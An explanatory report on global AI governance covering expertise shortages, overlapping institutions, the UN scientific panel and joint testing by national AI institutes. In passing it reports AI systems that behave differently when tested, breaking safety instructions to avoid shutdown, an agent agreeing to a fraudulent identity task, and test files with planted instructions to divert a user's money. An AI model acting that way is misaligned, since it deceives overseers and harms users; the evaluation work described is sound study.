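# Technical expertise, coordination and the division of risks in global AI governance

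## Three problems for any new international AI body

International AI governance is the work that governments, companies and scientists do across borders to gain the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its harms. No single authority runs it. It began mostly with statements of principle. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. In 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. Since 2023, governments have turned to building institutions. Britain set up a government institute to test and study advanced AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global forum on AI in 2025, and China launched its own organisation in Shanghai in July 2026.

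Much of this activity concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Any new body for frontier AI faces three problems: it has to recruit people who understand the technology, define its role among existing organisations, and decide which risks it will cover. How hard each problem is depends on the body's purpose.

### What an international body can do

Governments set an international organisation's mandate, meaning its tasks and their limits, in a treaty or resolution. The UN scientific panel, for example, has a mandate to assess evidence but not to recommend policy. An organisation's permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the daily work. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) gives the example of the Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose main job is to help states carry out the treaty.

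Scholars have sorted the possible tasks of an international AI body in several ways. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and found seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions and divided them among four hypothetical organisations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) sorted the tasks into five processes. For staffing, six functions matter most: assessing evidence, setting standards, testing models, verifying commitments, responding to incidents, and building capacity in poorer countries.

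Assessing evidence is the least demanding of these tasks because it requires respected researchers from many disciplines but no laboratory. A group of scientists reads the published research and tells governments where the field agrees and where it doesn't, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. This approach transfers imperfectly to AI, however. Maas and Villalobos report the objection that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data.

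Standards are agreed technical documents, such as a procedure for managing the risks of an AI system. Writing them requires engineers, as well as lawyers who can foresee how a regulator will use the text. Companies employ many of those engineers. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a conflict of interest, because the firms that help write a standard have the least to gain from a strict one.

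An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Running a good one takes machine-learning engineers, specialists in the subject of the test, computing power and model access, meaning whatever the developer lets an outside tester see or use. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes several difficulties with testing. A model may have memorised the answers during training. The best models now score almost perfectly on many tests, so those tests no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. One remedy is to examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but testers can do this with a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its internals.

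Verification means checking that a party keeps a commitment without relying on its word. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests what staff an AI equivalent would need. Its technical body has divisions for tracking chips and their manufacture, checking how owners use the chips, research controls and technical reviews, alongside lawyers and administrators. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on meters built into chips, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways of checking that protect private data, but none of these yet exists at the grade a treaty would require. *The Nuclear Analogy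 in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists three political limits of the nuclear comparison that recur in the literature: AI develops faster than institutions respond, private actors play a far larger part, and states share no view of the danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

An international body must know about AI incidents before it can respond to them. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents, in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. *International Organisations and AI*, from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and that language models sort the results. Using OECD data of this kind, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports about 400 recorded incidents in 2019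 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Press interest in AI also grew in those years, so the rise probably reflects both more harm and more reporting. A news monitor also cannot establish why a system failed, because that requires forensic engineers and the developer's own logs.

Capacity-building aims to give countries the staff, tools, computing power and access that let a public body judge AI systems for itself. It calls for teachers, development financiers and engineers who know the local languages and habits. The United Nations panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might run through mobile money, which safeguards built elsewhere may miss. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer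 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Why the expertise sits in a few companies

Testing, verification and incident work all depend on things that companies own. According to the United Nations panel, 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Private firms therefore make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

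Those firms have also grown more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of the field, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, model size, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. These are the models that governments worry about most, and scientists who rely on published papers learn less about them than about other models.

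AI researchers are somewhat more spread out than chips. Stanford HAI found that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and that the number moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017. But a good machine-learning researcher can't necessarily evaluate a frontier model well, and people mostly learn to do that where they can work on one.

The UN panel judges that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow the technology, and their experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that governments struggle both to build technical expertise and to keep it, and that audits need sustained access to details that companies do not publish. It concludes that private auditors should do most of the auditing under government oversight, partly so that no single institution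 controls it. There is some reason for caution about relying on private auditors. Roberts and colleagues recall that the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it concluded that the forum had not changed its corporate members' attitudes. Large technology companies had founded the forum together with academics and civil society groups. The case proves little about audits, since the Partnership is a discussion forum, but an auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill could face similar pressure.

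Access to models is a bigger obstacle than money, at least for rich states. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of what countries without frontier developers can achieve, puts the cost of independent testing and a supply of skilled people at tens of millions of dollars a year. A group of states could share that cost, but paying it would not give them access. Even the US government relies on developers' consent, though most of the leading ones are based in the US. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release.

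Regulators commonly gain technical expertise through secondment, the loan of an employee by one organisation to another. A developer might, for example, lend a test engineer to a regulator for a year. The UN panel suggests technical secondments as a way to build regulators' capacity. They quickly bring in current knowledge, which a permanent civil servant may lack after two years away from the laboratories. But they can also create a conflict of interest when the regulator judges a product made by the company to which the engineer will return.

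Up-to-date knowledge matters because the technology changes within months. The UN scientific panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Governments promised the panel in September 2024, the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, and the panel published its first report that July. At the measured rate, task length would double at least three times in those 22 months.

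### Who does what in late 2026

A new body would join what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with none in charge of the rest. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, trace the term to a 2004 article by Raustiala and Victor. For example, in 2023 the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, which does not answer to the G7 and has many more members, then built the system through which companies report on how they apply the code.

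Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, trace that chain and regard such overlap as a strength. The rough map below draws on their account and those of Tanner and colleagues, RTR and, for Shanghai, Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

| Body | What it does on AI | Nearest function |
|---|---|---|
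| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel writes assessments; the Dialogue brings together all 193 member states, next in May 2027 | Assessing evidence |
| UN agencies | The International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards and hosts the AI for Good summit; UNESCO helps countries assess their readiness for AI | Standards, capacity-building |
| OECD | Keeps a database of national policies, the incidents monitor and company reports on the G7 code | Evidence, incidents |
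| G7 | Agrees political commitments, including the Hiroshima code | Standards |
| National AI institutes | Test frontier models, some before release, and share methods through a network | Testing |
| European Union | Applies the AI Act, a binding law; its transparency rules took effect in August 2026, while duties for high-risk systems wait a further 16 months | Standards with legal force |
| Council of Europe | Drew up the first binding AI treaty, on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Standards with legal force |
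| Standards bodies (ISO, IEC, IEEE) | Write voluntary technical standards; the joint ISO and IEC committee has members from 59 countries | Standards |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | Links 29 founding states, outside the UN system, with an emphasis on access and development | Capacity-building |

Many bodies on the list write standards and principles for AI. None sends inspectors to check that states keep their promises about AI, and the OECD's monitor counts incidents but does not respond to them. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues called the regime complex weak because its members had some links but mostly worked in isolation. They did not think this isolation was harmful everywhere. Diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons and engineers who write risk procedures for businesses have little need to work together. Isolation does harm when several bodies do the same job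 in different ways, as with the competing sets of AI principles.

### Three questions for a designer

Put as questions, the problems are these:

1. Who will do the technical work, and what will developers and states let them see?
2. Which organisations already do part of the job, and on what terms will the new body work with them?
3. Which risks are the body's own, and which does it leave to others?

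The answer to one problem constrains the answers to the other two. Suppose governments worry about very large training runs and want an agreed limit on the computing power they use. Governments could ask a body to summarise the research on such runs. Its members could keep their university posts and read published papers without needing anyone's permission. They could also cover many other topics, as the UN panel's report does, ranging from farming to child safety. If a company published nothing, they would note the gap and continue their review.

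If the body has to verify a limit on AI training, its staff must know where the large stocks of chips are, enter data centres, and tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one without taking the owner's secrets. It therefore needs its own engineers and inspectors, and rights of entry that states and companies have to grant. It also needs different partners. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so its records would be the natural place to start counting chips. But Taiwan's disputed status makes any formal arrangement delicate, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges in its notes.

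The mandate would probably have to shrink too. An inspector who counts chips learns nothing about deepfakes, or about a small model that helps someone build a weapon. Each added risk would require its own specialists and another negotiation over access. States would also want the power to block decisions. The draft treaty lets its technical body decide quickly, but any member of the executive council can veto the decision. If states refused entry to their data centres altogether, then even with verification in the body's mandate, its staff would have little to work from except the declarations of the parties they were meant to check.

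## The UN scientific panel: expertise by appointment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works from other people's research. It has no laboratory and no right to examine a company's models. Its technical knowledge is limited to that of its 40 members, most of whom also work as university researchers. How far governments can rely on its reports depends on who picks the members and who checks their work.

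### Choosing the members

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Paragraph 1 creates a panel of 40 people who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. Their main task is an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly wanted this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may write, for example, that developers mostly test their own models, but it may not tell governments to require outside tests. The panel can also issue shorter thematic briefs and consult outside experts informally. Its mandate excludes military AI.

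Paragraph 2 requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and requires members to keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly named nobody to review these disclosures and did not order their publication.

Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General runs an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. The criteria are outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and genders. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Oweke, who had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted distance from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates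 and shrinking donor money.

The call for applications was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. UN staff could not sit on the panel. According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, however, three UN bodies reviewed the applicants: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

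The panel has 21 men and 19 women from 37 countries. The members elected two co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and Maria Ressa is a Filipino journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize. The biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* describe specialists in robotics, physics, linguistics, philosophy and children's rights as well as machine learning. That breadth suits a mandate that covers schools and farming, but judging by the biographies, few members test frontier models for a living.

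### The vote and the US objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution by consensus in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The list passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and many US allies voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank.

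Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent way".

The charge of overreach is weak when applied to the panel itself, which can't set rules or even recommend them. It is more reasonable as a worry about what could follow, because the panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, and a shared account of the dangers could become an argument for shared rules. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN published its criteria, but states voted on the whole list at once, so a government with doubts about one person couldn't reject only that person.

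For now the US vote does the panel little practical harm. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on it as individuals, and the members don't need the US government's permission to read published research. A body that had to test American models would be in a much weaker position.

### A report in under five months

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. At the United Nations briefing launching the report, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only to May. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

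The preliminary report covers seven domains: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. One example it gives of advancing capabilities is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. The top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel found no comparable progress in control. It says reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

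Other findings concern people far from any frontier laboratory. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

The panel acknowledges weak points in its evidence. One study found that employment among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel therefore drew no general conclusion about labour markets. It reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found little evidence on whether they work.

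Several of these gaps stem from what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments can act before the evidence is good, or they can wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The panel works quickly in response to this problem, and its speed is the main way it differs from older scientific bodies.

### Comparison with the climate and biodiversity panels

The usual models for such a body are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity and ecosystems, IPBES. Governments take part in nearly every stage of both. The comparison below draws on Oweke and the panel's own documents. Its account of the IPCC's approval procedure draws on *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

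| Step | IPCC and IPBES | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | The panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs |
| Choosing the questions | Governments help to define them | The panel, within the broad subject that the Assembly set |
| Writing | Experts | The 40 members |
| Reviewing drafts | Governments, over a long review | No review by governments or the UN |
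| Approving the summary | Governments, line by line at the IPCC | The members themselves |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years at the IPCC, three at IPBES | One year, with briefs in between |

The older procedure is slow because it gives so many people a say, and at the IPCC it has become harder as climate policy has grown more divisive. It would suit AI badly, because a report produced this way would probably be out of date before governments had approved it. The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam took less than half of one IPBES cycle.

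The new panel's freedom is partly accidental. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, which had plenaries to write their rules, the AI panel had to write its own while drafting its first report. Its members met mostly online, and most did not know the UN well.

In May 2025, before the Assembly settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course in which experts would write the annual report and a separate advisory council would review it and add footnotes. The council was meant to supply political legitimacy. Footnotes let objectors record a disagreement without deleting what the scientists wrote, and adding them takes far less time than approving a summary line by line.

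### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which covers some of the same ground. The countries that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain mandated the report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page describes the first edition as the work of 100 AI experts, with an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The experts had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. Governments therefore had a formal advisory role, which they lack in the UN panel, but scientists controlled the final text in both cases.

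The Safety Report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to make it safer. The UN panel also has to cover AI's benefits and its effects on jobs, languages and culture. Where their subjects overlap, the UN panel relies on the Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition on the evidence dilemma and on the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Another member of the UN panel, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is also named in the 2025 edition. Governments therefore shouldn't treat agreement between the two reports about frontier AI as two independent findings.

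The case for a separate UN panel depends on its wider subject and its place in the UN system, since it would be hard to justify for frontier risks alone. All 193 member states, including the many that had no representative on the Safety Report's advisory panel, receive its findings through a process they created.

### Independence and influence

Governments that have approved a summary of climate science can't easily disown it later. No government has endorsed the AI panel's findings in that way. Oweke warns that too much government involvement damages a scientific body's credibility, while complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant to policy. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

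At the launch, a journalist from the news agency AFP asked the co-chairs whether the ban on recommendations would limit the AI panel. The journalist said that the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years earlier, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since begun to tell governments what to do. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them undermines the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. The UN had created the Global Dialogue to handle the political side. Bengio added that scientists on the panel remain free to argue for policies elsewhere.

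The separation has one clear advantage at present. If governments had been required to approve the panel's summary, the United States would have helped edit a report from a body it had just voted against. That report describes in detail how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Line-by-line approval might have weakened those passages or delayed the whole report.

There is little evidence so far on whether governments will use an account that they did not approve. The first Dialogue ended without agreement on what its co-chairs called the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). But delegates met only a few days after the report came out, so the second Dialogue, in May 2027, will be a fairer test. Its co-chairs have to seek "common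 understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

Governments also limit the panel's independence in ways its critics rarely mention. They cannot change its text, but they appoint its members. Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide in the 2027 review of its digital agreements whether the panel continues, so the members write for readers who can close it down.

### Speed and scrutiny

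The panel describes its preliminary report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so governments received it before much of the outside checking had been done. Some small errors suggest haste. The reference list includes one study of medical translation three times under different numbers, and a cross-reference to the section on measurement leads to the section on market concentration. These errors don't show that any finding is wrong, but an ordinary round of review would have caught them and would probably have tested weightier claims too.

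Thematic briefs get less scrutiny than the annual report, according to Oweke. The first, on the summer 2026 break-in by AI agents, came out that September as an "advance unedited version" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

Tucker and colleagues, who study AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, have a different worry about method. The panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement, but its report presents a broad consensus with a note that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the content "the minimum we all agree on". A government can infer from this that the warnings are cautious, but not which stronger claims some members wanted to include or which of the published ones others doubted. The panel sets conflicting results side by side in the labour-market passage,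 and Tucker and colleagues want it to do so throughout, with standard terms for the strength of the evidence.

They also ask why the panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk so much prominence without explaining how it ranked its topics. The imbalance looks smaller in the body of the report, which has long passages on children, minority languages and human rights. The lack of a published method is still a fair criticism, because readers can't tell whether the panel ranked its topics carefully or followed the interests of its best-known members.

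Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes even the panel's definition of AI, comparing it with earlier ones. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped those words in 2023, and the EU's AI Act also omits them, although it keeps the idea that someone designs the system. The UN panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor the source of a system's objectives. Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people responsible, helps the industry and reflects Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its makers did not expect.

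The rest of the report largely answers the accusation that it hides people. The panel traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval, and notes that private firms make many of those decisions. At the launch, Bengio said that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives that they can change. Salvaggio's concern about how the definition may be used is stronger, because lawmakers copy definitions, as the EU copied much of the OECD's, and they may copy this one without the surrounding text.

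### Members from technology companies

Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at US technology companies. Judging by the biographies, these appear to be Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Several other members run or helped to found smaller AI firms. Oweke doubts that the panel can protect itself from the industry under these conditions, and notes that some of the large companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

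In a group that works by consensus, a few members can soften a sentence even though four can't outvote 36. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation, which gives a determined objector some room to influence the wording. There is no sign that anyone did so for an employer's benefit. The published text is often uncomfortable for the companies, for instance where the panel criticises them for designing the safety tests of their own products.

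Outsiders have no way to check panel members' interests. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of interests in the report, though they stress that this isn't evidence of capture. Other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee that reviews them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the declarations, having a committee, and setting rules for when a member must step aside. The pressure to act has since grown. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest over the panel's links to donors who had also financed AI companies. Members already have to make declarations, so publishing them would be an easy first step.

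The panel seems to gain only a little inside knowledge from its industry members, although such knowledge is the usual argument for accepting them. It still attracts much of the suspicion that comes with having them. Nickel works on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, which is close to the panel's hardest questions. But Barral's biography stresses AI research and healthcare, Abebe Tadesse runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and no member's biography mentions a current post at OpenAI or Anthropic. Company employees probably can't share confidential test results with the panel anyway.

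### Evidence the panel cannot collect

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them in its own account of AI's capabilities. Their examples are benchmark scores and the doubling time of software tasks. The objection is partly too strong, because the panel's chart of benchmark scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research group, and the work on software tasks in its references comes from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates developers' models. Still, outside groups can test only the models that companies let them use, and the panel can't run its own experiments to fill the gaps.

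In June 2026, weeks before the panel published its report, the US Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to disable two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. At the report's launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Even with a wider mandate, the panel could not have judged whether the suspension was justified, because it had no access to either model. The report's references on an earlier Mythos model include two publications by Anthropic and a post from Mozilla about using the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

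## The network of national AI institutes: shared testing

Unlike the UN panel, a national AI institute can run its own experiments. Ten of these government bodies, from nine countries and the European Union, pool part of their work in a network. Each institute answers to its own government, and the network isn't an international organisation. The members mostly share skilled labour. For example, one institute runs a model, another translates the questions, and a third checks the answers in its own language.

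Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and remain its members. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sharper focus on the science of testing. Two leading members, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names. The coordinator helps shape the joint work, but the announcement gave it no authority over the other institutes.

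### Two tests of language models

The network has published three joint testing exercises, starting with a pilot in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The US institute ran a benchmark in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The pilot report credits unnamed other members with "input", so their part is unknown.

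The second exercise, published in February 2025, was much larger. It mainly tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Singapore led the exercise and chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these into nine languages, partly by machine, and had native speakers check the translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

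Singapore's institute ran all the tests on its own software, Moonshot. A third model acted as judge and marked each reply as acceptable or not. People at the institutes then marked the replies in their own languages, and where a person and the judge disagreed, the person's mark counted.

On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable reply only about half the time. On privacy, though, each model did worse in English than in its best other language, one by about 8 percentage points and the other by about 14.

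The judge model was less reliable than its designers wanted. It disagreed with human markers on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The disagreements usually arose when a reply opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model answered that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge model accepted this answer, but the human marker rejected it. These results suggest that a network testing in many languages can't yet safely automate the marking, though it has an obvious reason to do so.

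Translation caused a different problem, because a request that is harmful under one country's laws or customs may be harmless under another's. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" did not work as a test in Canada, where the copyright has expired. Most languages also had few markers, and the published results come from a single run in each.

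### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chat to agents, AI systems that plan and use tools such as email or a code editor to carry out a task. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both strands.

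Singapore's part had 156 tasks per language, in English and eight other languages, with 132 simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something clearly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was harmless but a file contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a few tasks the request was vague. The agent had to send information to someone whose name matched several contacts, and the safe response was to ask which one. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. When Singapore's team translated them into Hindi, it replaced the Kenyan mobile-money service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

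One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other passed 23%. In the previous exercise, the best scores on particular kinds of harm had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues read the drop as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but only a rough one because the models and tasks had also changed.

The pass rates need even more caution. Markers failed agents for refusing an innocent task and, on the vague tasks, for being unable to use the tools. A low score therefore mixes dangerous behaviour with incompetence. Canada's team saw this clearly in Farsi, where agents often began a harmful task but left it half done because they couldn't use the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. France's institute concluded that testers should report a separate pass rate for each type of task.

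Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, and the testers counted at least seven such cases in English. One agent agreed to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. The judge models did worse than in the second exercise. Depending on the judge and the language, they disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient.

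For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks. All three started with the same settings, and each then varied different ones to see what changed the score. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better model solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in the easier set and about a tenth of those in the harder one. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped, and ten attempts at each puzzle gave little more certainty than five. Both findings could save money for an institute with little computing power, although Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may make better use of a higher text limit.

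Faulty puzzles may have lowered the scores. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, and four of ten attempts failed for that reason alone. In another, the test computer couldn't reach a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The summary of key findings also mistakenly swaps the two models' results for temperature, a setting that makes output more random when raised. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures, while Model F held steady.

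### What the members agree on

In San Diego the members listed eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they build it;
- publish their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and set it up accordingly;
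- check quality, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each test separately;
- explain the main findings to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these seem to be lessons from the exercises. For example, anyone who read the transcripts would have found the misnamed file. The list covers only good method and includes no criteria for deciding which results should worry a government or delay a release.

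The members left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, what to test first when money and time are short, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it. By the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, three institutes had published their own answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises these answers. France's institute advised starting with light tests and first asking what decision the result could change. Singapore's covered testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about material that could help an attacker, such as test data on chemical weapons or details of a successful jailbreak.

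The network also completed its first best-practice document at the Seoul meeting. The document builds on existing guidance from the US standards agency NIST and explains how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and track down faults. The members needed 20 months to reach this point, and they plan to address agents next, a year after testing them together.

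### Who runs the models

The exercises have given some members much more practice than others. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did. The table summarises their findings for the second and third exercises. The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which Britain led.

| Institute | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
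| Singapore | Led the language tests and ran the models | Led the fraud and leak tests and ran the models |
| United Kingdom | Led the cybersecurity part and ran the models | Led the cybersecurity part and ran the models |
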